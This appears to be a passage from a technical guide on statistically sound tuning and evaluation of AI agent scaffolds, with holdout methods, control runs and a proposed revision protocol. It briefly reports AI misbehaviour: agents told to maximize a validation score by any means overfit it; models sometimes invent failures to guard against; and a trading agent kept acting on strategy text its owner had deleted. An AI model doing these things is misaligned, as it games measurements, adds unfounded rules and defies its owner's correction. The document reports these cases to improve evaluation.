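An agent that manages its own revisions also has to decide whether to try a new idea or retest one that looked good. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, October 2026) tested how well five language models make this choice. Each model ran a simulated laboratory search for a good protein variant, with 60 measurements in 15 rounds of four. Every measurement had random error of about 7%, and the researchers knew each candidate's true value. The table shows the results on an artificial set of candidates, where the starting candidate had a value of 6.87 and the best possible value was 8.76.

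| Model or rule | Share of measurements spent on retests | True value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple fixed rule | 24% | 7.87 |
| Rule that learns from its readings | 38% | 7.93 |

Every model chose a worse candidate than the simple rule did. That rule retested its current best candidate once a round and otherwise tried small changes to it. The comparison slightly favors the rule, because Karim and Keon set its number of retests after seeing which number worked best.

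The three models that retested most chose well among the candidates they had measured, but they had measured too few. Giving them a summary of their past readings changed their share of retests by at most five percentage points, while giving them a list of ten untried candidates cut that share sharply. On data from a real protein, two of these models tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per search without the list, and their final choices were much better with it.

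Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. It explored widely, but in 78% of its searches on the artificial set it chose a candidate it had measured only once. Replacing its last round with retests of its leading candidates recovered only about a quarter of the loss from choosing the wrong candidate, because four retests were too few to check dozens of candidates measured only once.

The best share of retests varied between datasets. On the artificial set, the ten best candidates all lay within about a third of the typical measurement error, and one retest a round gave the best results. On two real proteins, the leading candidates were much further apart. The simple rule did best there with no retests until the researchers raised the noise to about four times its normal level on one protein and eight times on the other.

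The models had no tools and no memory beyond a record of past results, so a better-equipped agent might do better. Even so, a company that lets an agent plan its own tests should probably decide for itself what share of those tests are retests. Revisions to a working scaffold often differ by a few points, while a month of paired outcomes has an error of about 9 points. A promising revision will therefore usually need at least one more month of cases before the agent builds on it.

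## Measuring the real gain after tuning

After a year of tuning, a company may have a dozen accepted revisions, each with a measured gain. Because of the winner's curse, the sum of those gains will usually be too high. To find out how much the agent has improved, the company has to test it on cases that were not used in the tuning.

### Setting cases aside

An audit set is a group of cases that nobody uses to write or choose a revision. The company should draw these cases at random as they arrive, before anyone knows their outcomes, because people who pick them afterward tend to leave out the odd ones. It should also keep related cases together, either all in the audit set or all out of it, because a developer who has read four disputes over the same faulty shipment has learned a good deal about the fifth.

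The formula for paired comparisons gives the size of the set. A year of revisions changes an agent more than one edit does, so the original and current versions will disagree more often. The table assumes that they disagree on 30% of cases and that the company wants 80% power.

| True gain from all the tuning | Audit cases needed, each run under both versions |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 930 |
| 10 points | about 230 |
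| 15 points | about 100 |
| 20 points | about 50 |

If the refund company reserves a quarter of its disputes for auditing, it has 60 audit cases after a year and 15 disputes a month left for tuning. Even if it could run both versions on all 60 cases, it could reliably detect only gains of about 19 points or more.

An audit set becomes less reliable as people use it. Suppose a developer scores 12 versions on the same 100 audit cases and keeps the best. If all 12 are equally good and any two get different results on 15% of cases, the top score will be about 4 percentage points above the average through luck. Reading the failed cases does more damage than reading the score, because the developer may then write rules for those cases. The company will then need new audit cases. It helps if someone else runs the audit and gives the developer only the final score.

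### The reusable holdout

Computer scientists have looked for ways to reuse an audit set safely. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a method called Thresholdout. The developer can study one set of cases freely, while a program controls access to a second set, the holdout. It handles each version as follows:

1. The program calculates the version's success rate on both sets.
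2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, the program returns the rate on the development set. The developer learns only that the two rates roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout rate with noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing any one person's data. Here the noise hides the effect of any single holdout case, so the developer can't gradually fit the agent to those cases. With a large holdout, the developer can test a huge number of versions, as long as few of them overfit.

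The guarantee requires far more cases than most agents produce. Suppose the refund company wants to check 12 versions, with a budget of one and a 95% chance that every answer is within 10 points of the truth. The theorem requires about a million holdout cases. If the company fixed all 12 versions before looking at any results, about 310 cases would be enough. Dwork and colleagues preferred simple formulas to tight ones, so the million is surely too high, but even a thousandth of that number would take the company more than four years to collect.

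### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants submit predictions repeatedly and see a public score each time. To show how someone could exploit this without any skill, Blum and Hardt simulated random answers to yes-or-no questions, 4,000 of which counted toward the public score. They kept the submissions that scored above half and combined them by majority vote. The combined answers scored well above 50% on those 4,000 questions and about 50% on the rest.

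The Ladder records the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step, the contestant sees the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, the contestant sees the old best score. With a step of 10 points, the best score can improve only about ten times, which limits the number of different score histories a contestant could see. Each history leads to one next submission, so few submissions could have misleading scores. For k submissions and n cases, the error grows at most in proportion to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard it can grow as √(k/n), which rises much faster with k.

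This guarantee is also useless with few cases. For 12 versions and 60 cases, the best choice of step guarantees only that the error is below about 80 points. With a step of 10 points, the company would need about 3,900 cases to guarantee an error below 20 points.

A stricter version does better. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reveal only whether each new version beat the best so far. After T tests, the j-th improvement could have come at the end of any of N = C(T − 1, j − 1) sequences of answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score of that version is then within

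√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

of its true rate. Suppose the company tests 12 versions, stops after three improvements at most, and divides a 5% chance of error equally among the three. At the third improvement, N is 55 and the limit is 27 points with 60 cases, or 10 points with 440. An ordinary 95% interval for one version chosen in advance would extend 12 points to either side with 60 cases. A team with several hundred replayable cases could use this method, but the developer must see nothing from those cases except the yes-or-no answers.

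Blum and Hardt also describe a variant that sets the step automatically, at one standard error of the paired difference. If two agent versions disagree on 15% of 60 cases, the step is 5 points. Blum and Hardt call this use of a significance test mainly heuristic, since it doesn't correct for repeated tests. It is still a sensible way to run an audit, because small lucky gains don't change the score the developer sees.

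### Why heavily used benchmarks still work

Researchers have reused popular benchmarks for years, and the results have held up much better than these worst-case calculations would suggest. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old tests corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If researchers had merely fitted their models to the old images, the later models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

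A tuned agent may score lower on new cases because the developer fitted it to the old ones, because the new cases are harder, or by chance. Running the original version on the new cases helps separate these explanations, since harder cases should lower its score too.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Each competition had a public test set that contestants could use repeatedly and a private one used to pick the winner. Scores on the two sets usually agreed closely, and any overfitting typically lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

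Roelofs and colleagues found an unusual gap between public and private scores in five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In two of the five, the organizers had not split the public and private sets at random. The other three had only 90, 209 and 400 public cases. Three more competitions had 300 public cases or fewer but no unusual gap, so about half of the very small competitions had one. Chance could have produced some of those gaps without any overfitting, but they would still mislead a developer relying on a small test set.

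Similar evidence comes from tuning the settings of ordinary machine-learning models. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer found in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) that in about 10% of cases, tuning chose settings that did worse on new data than the default or the first settings tried. They consider this a particular concern when data is limited.

### Short strategies and small samples

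Bertran and colleagues tested one explanation for the good record of benchmarks. Successful machine learning strategies may have descriptions too short to encode the quirks of particular test cases. An AI agent searched for good ways to train a model on each of eight datasets, using scores from a validation set. A second agent condensed its strategy into at most 32 tokens. A third agent trained its own model using this short prompt and the training data, without the validation data or earlier code. In 38 of 41 comparisons, the new model's score was no more than 5% below the original's. Agents that saw only yes-or-no answers did at least as well on new data as agents that saw full scores.

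The researchers then gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on new data. Another agent could not reproduce any of those 38 advantages from a prompt of 128 tokens. This reproduction test also raised a false alarm at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

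This explanation gives little reassurance to a developer with 20 cases. In the main experiments, where the agents saw only scores or yes-or-no answers, every validation set had at least 5,000 examples. Suppose a developer picks one of 1,000 possible rules, each short enough to describe in a few words. The same kind of bound, at 95% confidence, limits the error in the winning rule's score to 3.3 points with 5,000 cases but 51 points with 20, so even a short rule can win by luck on the smaller set. Hu and Tang also found that small selection sets overstated the gains much more than large ones did.

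The reproduction test may still be useful for a tuned agent. A developer could summarize a year of prompt changes in a few sentences, add only that summary to the original prompt, and score the new prompt on new cases. If it does as well as the full tuned prompt, most of the added rules are probably unnecessary. But Bertran and colleagues studied strategies for training models, and a support agent may need a long list of product rules.

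### What the same effort could have bought

Tuning can improve an agent and still be a poor use of money. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, whose optimizer produced no average gain on separate tasks, also compared it with a much simpler method, which ran the original scaffold five times on each task and chose one of the five attempts. The optimizer got the same budget of five rounds. The comparison used all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, and averaged results over three models.

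| Method | Success without test programs | Success with test programs |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Original scaffold, best of five attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Scaffold revised over five rounds | 67.4% | 69.7% |

The first column is closer to live work because the model had to pick its best attempt itself. A refund agent could do the same by drafting five settlements and sending the one it judges best. In the second column, a program checked each attempt and the method kept any that passed, which a refund agent can't do with a real customer.

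The two budgets are equal only during the experiment. Repeated sampling means paying for five attempts on every future task, whereas a good scaffold adds expense only once. For an agent that handles thousands of cases a month, even a modest lasting improvement to the scaffold could be worth more than repeated sampling. At 20 cases a month, extra attempts are cheap, so the company should probably try them before spending months on revisions.

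Revising the scaffold worked much better in long games. On 25 puzzle games, GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 38.2 when it could revise its scaffold as it played, and 21.1 when the scaffold was fixed and it could only refine its play. On five simulation games with a 12-hour limit, revision raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that games leave more room for improvement than Terminal-Bench and depend more on specialized tools.

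Later work shows that revised scaffolds can also help on new tasks. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used 110 software repair tasks for revision, 50 for choosing among versions and 108 newer ones for the final test. The starting scaffold solved 34.0% of the test tasks, an existing optimizer raised this to 39.2%, and their own optimizer raised it to 42.3%. Their optimizer can try a draft edit on real tasks before submitting it, and counts a task as fixed only if the draft passes twice. On still newer tasks in five programming languages, their optimizer reached 37.7%, compared with 29.3% for the strongest other method.

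The difference from the earlier result may come from the larger task sets, or from the lower starting score (34% instead of 63%). Some of it may also be noise. The unchanged starting scaffold scored 31.8% when Wang, Ge and colleagues tested it again, and their error margins reflect repeated runs but not the choice of test tasks. Even so, an 8-point gain on tasks the optimizer had no access to is good evidence that revision can work when each edit gets a real trial first.

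### Reporting a score after a search

A search often ends with a shortlist of good versions, and the team wants a single score that luck hasn't inflated. The deflated Sharpe ratio estimates how much luck a search could have added to the best score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes SIREN, a method that measures the shortlist again on separate cases. The team first freezes the shortlist, then splits the new cases at random into two parts. It uses one part to give each version a weight and the other to measure the weighted average score. It does this for ten random splits and averages the results. To get a confidence interval, SIREN randomly reweights the cases many times, which accounts for their effect on both the version weights and the scores.

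Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 models on exam questions in mathematics and law. On average, the highest score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. But the reference uses SIREN's own weights, which give a prompt that answers 40% of questions correctly only about 11% more weight than one that answers 30%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, and the best prompt should score above it even without luck. The researchers acknowledge that these gaps reflect both error and a difference in what the methods measure.

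In another comparison, which is easier to interpret, they picked the top version on one part of the cases and measured it on the other, again over ten splits. The scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the highest score on all the cases, and this gap is a better estimate of how much luck raised the winner's score in these tests. A developer can run this check in a few lines of code. SIREN's guarantees apply only to large samples and only after the search has ended, so a team that resumes tuning after seeing the result needs new cases for the next report. A team that has already settled on one version doesn't need SIREN and can score that version on new cases.

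### Testing an unchanged copy

Developers often describe progress by listing the cases that a new version fixed, but an unchanged agent will also appear to fix some cases and break others. Xu, Yan and colleagues measured this in *Phantom Gains* (2026) while studying whether a small language model could improve by training on its own answers. They evaluated an untrained copy in the same way as the trained models, using 200 mathematics problems. When they judged each problem by one answer, the untrained copy appeared to have learned 6 problems and forgotten 9. When they used 128 answers per problem, none appeared learned and only one appeared forgotten.

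The one-answer test used the setting that is supposed to make a model's output repeatable, but 16 of 200 results changed between two runs when the server processed 64 requests at a time. Most of these changes happened because the server processed many requests together. When it processed one request at a time, 4 of the 200 results still changed.

A single control run can also mislead. Xu, Yan and colleagues looked at 25 hard problems that the untrained model had failed in all 128 attempts. In a second set of 128 attempts, the same model solved 7 of them once each. Requiring at least two successes would have removed all seven, but this stricter rule was less reliable across the study's 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model. In the 110 ordered comparisons between them, it still produced false gains on 5.8% of such problems, and on 13.6% in the worst comparison. The researchers therefore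 combined all 11 evaluations into one baseline and tested each problem against it.

These extra controls required no additional runs, because every experiment had begun by evaluating the same untrained model. A company can save money in the same way by keeping the results each time it reruns its original agent on the audit set, but the results are comparable only if the evaluation stays the same. In one of the study's comparisons, a fixed limit on answer length made the most effective training method look the most harmful.

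### The comparison to run

To measure the total gain, the company should freeze the current version, collect new cases, and run three agents on them: the original, the current version, and a second copy of the original as a control. All three should use the same tools, time limits and grading rules. If the company has also changed models, it should run the original scaffold with the new model, because otherwise it can't tell whether the gain came from the tuning or the model. An outside reviewer should select the cases after the freeze, and should ask for the original's saved files, not its old score.

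Suppose an agent handles cases that the company can replay, and the three runs on 230 new cases give these results.

| Run | Successes | Cases gained from the first run | Cases lost from the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first run | 138 (60%) | | |
| Original, second run | 139 (60%) | 18 | 17 |
| Current version | 161 (70%) | 46 | 23 |

The current version gained 10 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 17, so the tuning probably helped. But reporting that the team "fixed 46 cases" would be misleading, because an unchanged copy gained 18 cases. More runs of the original would show how much these counts normally vary and give a steadier baseline.

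The refund company can't run three agents on one real dispute. If it randomly assigns new disputes to the original and current versions for six months, each gets 60, and the standard error of the difference is about 9 points. The test could reliably detect only gains of about 25 points or more. The company could instead leave a random fifth of disputes with the original version from the start of the year. After 240 disputes the standard error would be about 8 points, but the comparison would measure the average gain across all the versions used that year, not the gain from the latest one. Customers in that fifth would also miss any improvement.

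A blind review can provide a paired comparison. The company gives all three agents the documents from each new dispute, with payments switched off, and staff judge the proposed settlements without knowing which agent produced them. Staff don't have to wait for customers to respond, so they can review 20 disputes as soon as the month ends. But like a replay, a blind review can't show how customers would respond.

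## Rules for revising and stopping, with a worked year

A fix for a broken date reader and a reworded greeting shouldn't need the same evidence. The protocol proposed here sorts changes into three classes and sets a standard of proof for each. Most of its rules come from results already described, but nobody has tested the protocol as a whole. Its numbers suit an agent with 20 outcomes a month, and a team with more cases should recalculate them.

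### Repairs, safeguards and tuning

A *repair* removes a defect the developer can reproduce. A *safeguard* prevents a rare but severe failure, usually with a gate. *Tuning* is any change meant to improve the average result, such as a new prompt or a different threshold. If a change's type is unclear, the developer should treat it as tuning.

| | Repair | Safeguard | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may trigger it | One failure that someone can trace in the records or reproduce from saved inputs | One severe failure or near miss | A scheduled review of several months of outcomes |
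| What evidence accepts it | The failure disappears on the saved case, and earlier successes still succeed | It blocks the saved case, and it should save more than it costs in blocked good cases | A test written down beforehand, on cases nobody used to write the revision |
| What reverses it | The defect returns, or the repair breaks other cases | A review finds that it costs more than it saves, or that another protection does the same job | A stop for harm, or a poor result when the company measures it again |

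Repairs don't require a live success rate because the developer can see the cause of the fault. In Barton and colleagues' trading fleet, 24 of the 35 positions opened in one 48-hour window had no protective order because the software hit a quota error and didn't try again, a fault that a team can fix the same day.

To check a repair, the developer reruns the saved case five times with each version, then replays about 30 disputes that the agent used to win. The old version should replay those 30 too, since even an unchanged agent loses a few. Some defects are easy to miss because the software reports success. In one of Barton and colleagues' tests, 14.9% of tool calls returned an error although the connection had worked.

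Developers will be tempted to avoid a long test by calling a change a repair, so the protocol requires a second person to reproduce the failure from the saved inputs. If the agent fails the saved case in only two of five attempts and nobody can find a specific cause, a prompt edit meant to make the failure rarer counts as tuning.

A safeguard can go live on the day of the failure, because a second severe failure could do more harm than months of unnecessary blocking. The developer must point to a real case that the safeguard would have blocked, since models sometimes invent failures to guard against. The safeguard should be code, not an instruction to the model. In a study by Barton and colleagues, some agents stated, before opening a leveraged trade, how far the price could move before the exchange would force the position closed. These agents took positions of the same size as the others,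 but 5.8% of their trades ended in a forced closure, compared with 1.2% for the rest. Stating the figure clearly didn't prevent forced closures, though it probably didn't cause them either, since the researchers think the more aggressive agents were more likely to state it.

The company should review what the gate blocked and what those cases cost after three months or 20 blocked cases, whichever comes first. A year without the severe failure is no reason to remove the gate, because that would also be expected if the gate were working.

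### What to write down before a tuning test

A bad month alone never triggers tuning, because an ordinary month will probably follow even without it. A control chart still monitors the agent between reviews, and an alarm on the chart starts a search for a specific cause, which may lead to a repair.

At the scheduled review, the developer reads several months of failures together, chooses one problem and fills in a page like this before running the revision on any test case.

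| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | Check the courier's delivery record before making an offer |
| Reason | In the last 100 disputes, 14 of the 40 failures contradicted that record |
| Expected effect | Winning 10 of those 14 would add 10 points |
| Success in the replay | Staff who don't know which version wrote the settlement judge it correct |
| Success in the live test | The customer accepts, with no appeal within 30 days |
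| Exclusions | Only disputes that arrived while the payment system was down |
| Replay cases | 100 recorded disputes that the developer hasn't read |
| Live cases | The next 40 disputes, assigned to the two versions at random, by shipment |
| Looks | Halfway through the replay, at its end, and at the end of the live test |
| Passing marks | A lead of 3 cases in the replay, and no large deficit in the live test |

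The expected effect helps the developer decide whether a test is worth running. If the developer expects a two-point effect, 100 paired cases are too few to detect it, and the change should be held for a larger revision. Fixing the definition of success keeps the developer from trying different definitions until one gives a positive result. Barton and colleagues once tried 35 overlapping definitions of a trading pattern and found one with a positive result, which is about what chance would produce. They also recalculated one p-value as data came in, and it went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277. A developer who could choose when to stop could therefore have reported either a significant result or a nonsignificant one.

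The page needs to be dated and stored somewhere safe. Henry Zhang built a system for testing trading ideas that fingerprints the rules, data and passing marks before the first result, and any change to them starts a new campaign. But one specification was kept in a temporary folder and had disappeared by the final test. Before opening the final data, Zhang reconstructed it and confirmed that it reproduced an earlier score to six decimal places. The system now stores the specification with the log.

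### Running the test and deciding

**Interval and bundling.** The company tests one tuning revision at a time and starts a new one at most once every four months. That leaves one month for writing and replay, two for 40 live disputes and one for late appeals. More frequent changes would leave too few outcomes for each version. Barton and colleagues warn that they can also favor the wrong ideas, because an agent retuned on its early activity suits the market conditions of that period, and strategies meant for rare events look bad.

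Small edits that address the same problem should go into one revision. If four edits add 3 points each, the bundle adds 12, which is much easier to detect. But if the edits' effects are independent and average zero, the standard deviation of the four edits' combined effect is only twice that of one edit, and a good edit's gain can mask a harmful edit's loss. The developer should therefore keep the edits separable and leave repairs and safeguards out of the bundle.

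**Passing marks.** The lead a candidate needs in the replay depends on how easily the company can undo the change and what it costs to keep. The marks below assume 100 cases, with the versions getting different results on 20 of them.

| Kind of revision | Required lead | Chance that a useless revision passes | Chance that a 10-point improvement passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, no added cost | 1 case | 46% | 99% |
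| Easy to undo, with a cost worth about 1 point | 3 cases | 29% | 96% |
| Hard to undo | 8 cases | 5% | 72% |

The first two marks come from the Bayesian threshold, calculated with the mix of large revisions in the worked year below. The third is an ordinary 5% test. A team that wants to check continuously should use the betting test instead. The developer mustn't lower any of these marks after a near miss. Henry Zhang didn't approve one of his option strategies even though it met seven of eight conditions and narrowly missed the last.

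Restoring an old prompt doesn't always undo a revision. Barton and colleagues found an agent that opened 31 of 32 positions under strategy text its owner had deleted and still cited that text three weeks later. A change is easy to undo only if the company can restore the agent's memory along with its prompt.

The developer stops the test immediately after a severe failure, or halfway through the replay if the candidate trails by three or more cases. The halfway rule would wrongly stop fewer than 1% of revisions that raise the success rate by ten points, and would catch about 80% of those that lower it by ten points. Each halfway stop leaves 50 unread cases for testing another idea.

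In the live test, the company drops the candidate if it is four or more wins behind after 20 outcomes for each version. This check is weak because it catches only about a third of revisions that lower the win rate by ten points. It also drops 13% of revisions that have no effect and 3% of those that raise the rate by ten points. The company runs the live test mainly to find problems that a replay can't show, such as customers appealing more often.

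Tuning also stops for the year when the company has used up its three tests or its unread cases. Repairs and safeguards continue.

**After acceptance.** The score that got a revision accepted tends to be too high because of the winner's curse, so later revisions shouldn't have to beat it. Instead, the company runs the old and new versions on the next 40 disputes, compares them in a blind review, and records that result. With 20% disagreement between the versions, the standard error is 7 points, which is small enough to notice a serious mistake but too large to confirm a small gain. The audit set stays closed until the end of the year.

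The trial log should include the written page, the model and the scores for each version tried. It should also record who has read which cases, because at this volume there are likely to be more ideas to test than unread cases to test them on.

### One year and 240 disputes

Suppose the refund agent starts the year with a 60% success rate and the developer has time for either 12 small edits or 3 large revisions. Each change has a 3 in 12 chance of helping, a 5 in 12 chance of doing nothing and a 4 in 12 chance of doing harm. When a change has an effect, a small edit raises or lowers the success rate by 5 points and a large revision by 10. On average, the helpful small edits would add 15 points in total and the helpful large revisions 7.5, so these assumptions favor the small edits.

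The company also has 300 recorded disputes from earlier years that the developer hasn't read, enough to replay 25 cases for each small edit or 100 for each large revision. Assume that staff can judge from the documents which settlements would have succeeded. Assume also that small edits change the result of 15% of cases and large revisions 20%, that their effects add up, that cases are independent, and that conditions stay the same.

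There are four plans to compare:

- Small edits, live only. Each month, the company assigns 10 disputes to the incumbent and 10 to the new edit, and keeps whichever wins more, with ties going to the incumbent.
- Small edits with replay. The company keeps an edit if it leads on its 25 replayed cases.
- Large revisions, live only. Each revision gets four months, with 40 disputes for each version, under the same keep-if-better rule.
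- Large revisions under the protocol. Each needs a lead of 3 in 100 replayed cases, then has to survive the live test.

Under the first plan, a useless edit gets the better result in its month 41% of the time, a helpful one 50% and a harmful one 32%. Over 12 edits, the company keeps an average of 1.5 helpful edits, 2.0 useless ones and 1.3 harmful ones. The helpful edits add 7.5 points and the harmful ones subtract 6.5, for a net gain of one point over the year.

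Under the protocol, a helpful revision passes the replay 96% of the time and the live test 97% of the time, so it passes both 93% of the time. Harmful revisions almost never pass the replay. The expected gain is therefore 3 × 0.25 × 0.93 × 10, or about 7 points.

| Plan | Useless or harmful revisions kept | Helpful gains missed | Success rate at year's end | Wins in 240 disputes | Chance of ending below 60% |
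|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0 | | 60% | 144 | 0 |
| 12 small edits, live only | 3.4 | 7.5 points | 61% | 145 | 1 in 3 |
| 12 small edits, with replay | 2.7 | 5.2 points | 66% | 151 | 1 in 7 |
| 3 large revisions, live only | 0.7 | 1.5 points | 64% | 147 | 1 in 10 |
| 3 large revisions, protocol | 0.3 | 0.6 points | 67% | 151 | almost none |

Both replay and larger revisions help, and replay helps more. The agent wins about the same number of disputes in the year under either plan with replay. The protocol's main advantage over small edits with replay is that it keeps fewer bad changes, so the scaffold is simpler and there is almost no risk of making the agent worse.

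The protocol's results are more uneven than the averages suggest. In about 45% of years, none of the three revisions both helps and passes, and the company ends where it began. A manager who expects visible progress every quarter will find that hard to accept. The company also can't repeat this plan every year, because it gets only 240 new disputes and the developer has to read some of them to find ideas. The second year may have room for only two large revisions.

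### Assumptions that change the ranking

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the success rate at the end of the year.

| Changed assumption | Small, live only | Small, with replay | Large, live only | Large, protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 66% | 64% | 67% |
| Staff judgments are unrelated to real outcomes | 61% | 58% | 64% | 60% |
| Large revisions move the rate by only 5 points | 61% | 66% | 61% | 62% |
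| Small edits move the rate by 10 points | 68% | 81% | 64% | 67% |
| Half of all revisions help and 1 in 12 harms | 73% | 79% | 72% | 74% |

The protocol depends most on the replay being valid. If staff approve settlements that customers reject, revisions pass the replay more or less at random, and the live test is too small to correct the mistake. Before relying on replay, the company should have staff judge about 50 past settlements without seeing how they ended, and check whether the ones they approved did better than the rest.

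If small edits help as much as large revisions, it is better to make more of them. This is likely in a new agent's first weeks, when a single line can fix a common mistake. Many of those fixes would count as repairs anyway.

The last row describes a developer whose ideas are usually good. In this case, releasing all 12 small edits without checking any outcomes would bring the agent to 85%, a better result than testing them first. With the original mix, the same policy would bring it down to 55%. A company can find out which kind of developer it has only by replaying a good number of old revisions. Until then, the cautious plan seems the better choice for an agent that already works.

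### A protocol from finance

*A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018) provides a checklist for people who test trading strategies on past prices. It shows why they need one with the example of a strategy that bought stocks whose ticker symbols had S as the third letter and bet against those with U. The strategy earned nearly 6% a year more than its risk would explain. Someone could have found it in data from 1963 to 1988 and then "confirmed" it on data from 1989 to 2015, when it did even better. With thousands of possible letter combinations, a few will pass in both periods by chance.

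Their checklist has seven headings: the reason for the research, multiple testing, the choice of data, cross-validation, changes in the market, complexity and research culture. Much of it matches the tuning rules. Researchers should have a reason before they look at the data, record everything they try, and fix the sample and the treatment of outliers in advance. If a model fails on held-out data and the researcher changes it until it passes, Arnott and colleagues no longer count that data as held out.

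They are stricter about live models. When a strategy does worse than its backtest, they advise against adjusting it, because the backtest was probably too optimistic and fitting the strategy to the latest results will make that problem worse. This is good advice for tuning, but the refund agent that misreads dates needs a repair, and their checklist has no separate route for repairs or urgent safeguards. It also gives no sample sizes or stopping rules, so two teams could follow it and accept very different evidence.

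They stress that nobody should aim to eliminate all false positives, since rejecting every strategy would achieve that. They also warn that research assistants have an incentive to find results their supervisor will like. A developer who delegates a test to a coding agent should likewise give it the written page without saying which result they want.

### Guidance on adaptive clinical trials

Drug regulators have dealt for decades with people who want to change a study while it is running. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published for comment a draft guideline on this from the International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates drug rules between countries. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on results gathered during the trial. It doesn't cover unplanned changes,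 so a developer who rewrites the candidate's prompt halfway through a test, without having planned to, isn't running an adaptive test by this definition.

The draft says sponsors (the companies running trials) should keep adaptations few and simple, and should specify how many times they will look at the results, when they will look, and the rule for each decision. It warns that changing a trial's size based on early results can more than double the false positive rate if the sponsor then uses an ordinary analysis. It also recommends treating futility rules as guidelines that the sponsor may override. The betting test allows such overrides too.

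Two of its recommendations would improve most tests of agents. First, an independent committee should see the interim results, but the sponsor, doctors and patients should not. In a small company, a colleague can take the committee's place. Second, when a trial stops early, the sponsor should report the result twice, once as it stood at the decision to stop and once with the outcomes that arrived afterward. The refund company should do the same whenever appeals are still open at the end of a test.

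The draft also notes that adaptive designs may not suit trials that enroll people much faster than outcomes arrive. The same caution applies to a forecasting agent whose questions take three months to resolve.

The regulators' standard of proof is too strict for most tuning. It fits changes that are hard to undo. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug to many patients for years, while the refund company can restore last month's prompt in minutes. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20*, from RAPS, a news service for regulatory specialists, reports one industry objection that many of the draft's considerations apply equally to trials with a fixed design. The same is true of tuning, since a test with a single look also needs a definition of success and a list of exclusions.

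E20, which ICH released for comment on June 25, 2025, was apparently still a draft in early December 2026. ICH adopted an annex on good clinical practice in June 2026, and *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) lists three guidelines on clinical studies as moving forward, but E20 is not among them. In November, ICH adopted a guideline on how long drugs stay stable, according to RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*. Existing national guidance remains valid until E20 is final. The US guidance was published five and a half years before the E20 draft, as *ICH E20 "Adaptive Designs For Clinical Trials" and FDA Guidance* (2025) points out.

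### A one-page check for a reviewer

Someone other than the developer should be able to answer these questions from the records in about half an hour. Questions 1 to 4 apply to every change, and the rest only to tuning. If the answer to question 5, 6 or 7 is no, the result may still justify trying the idea again on new cases, but it isn't evidence for keeping the revision.

1. Is the change a repair, a safeguard or tuning, and does it include anything from another class?
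2. For a repair or safeguard, can you reproduce the defect or find the severe case in the records?
3. Did the new code or instruction actually run, and what did it do to cases that used to succeed?
4. Can the team restore the previous version today, including the agent's memory?
5. Does the written page have an earlier date than the first test result?
6. Did the developer leave the test cases unread until the revision was final?
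7. Do the metric, exclusions, number of cases and looks match the page?
8. How many versions does the log show for these cases, counting the dropped ones, and does the passing mark allow for that number?
9. In a replay, could either version have had information from after the original date?
10. How many separate shipments, days or events do the cases come from?
11. Does the candidate still lead if you remove its best shipment or largest trade?
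12. How much did the score change when the team ran the incumbent twice?
13. Which outcomes were still open at the decision, and what happened to them?
14. Who will measure the accepted version again, on which cases and by what date?
15. How many tests and unread cases does the company have left this year?
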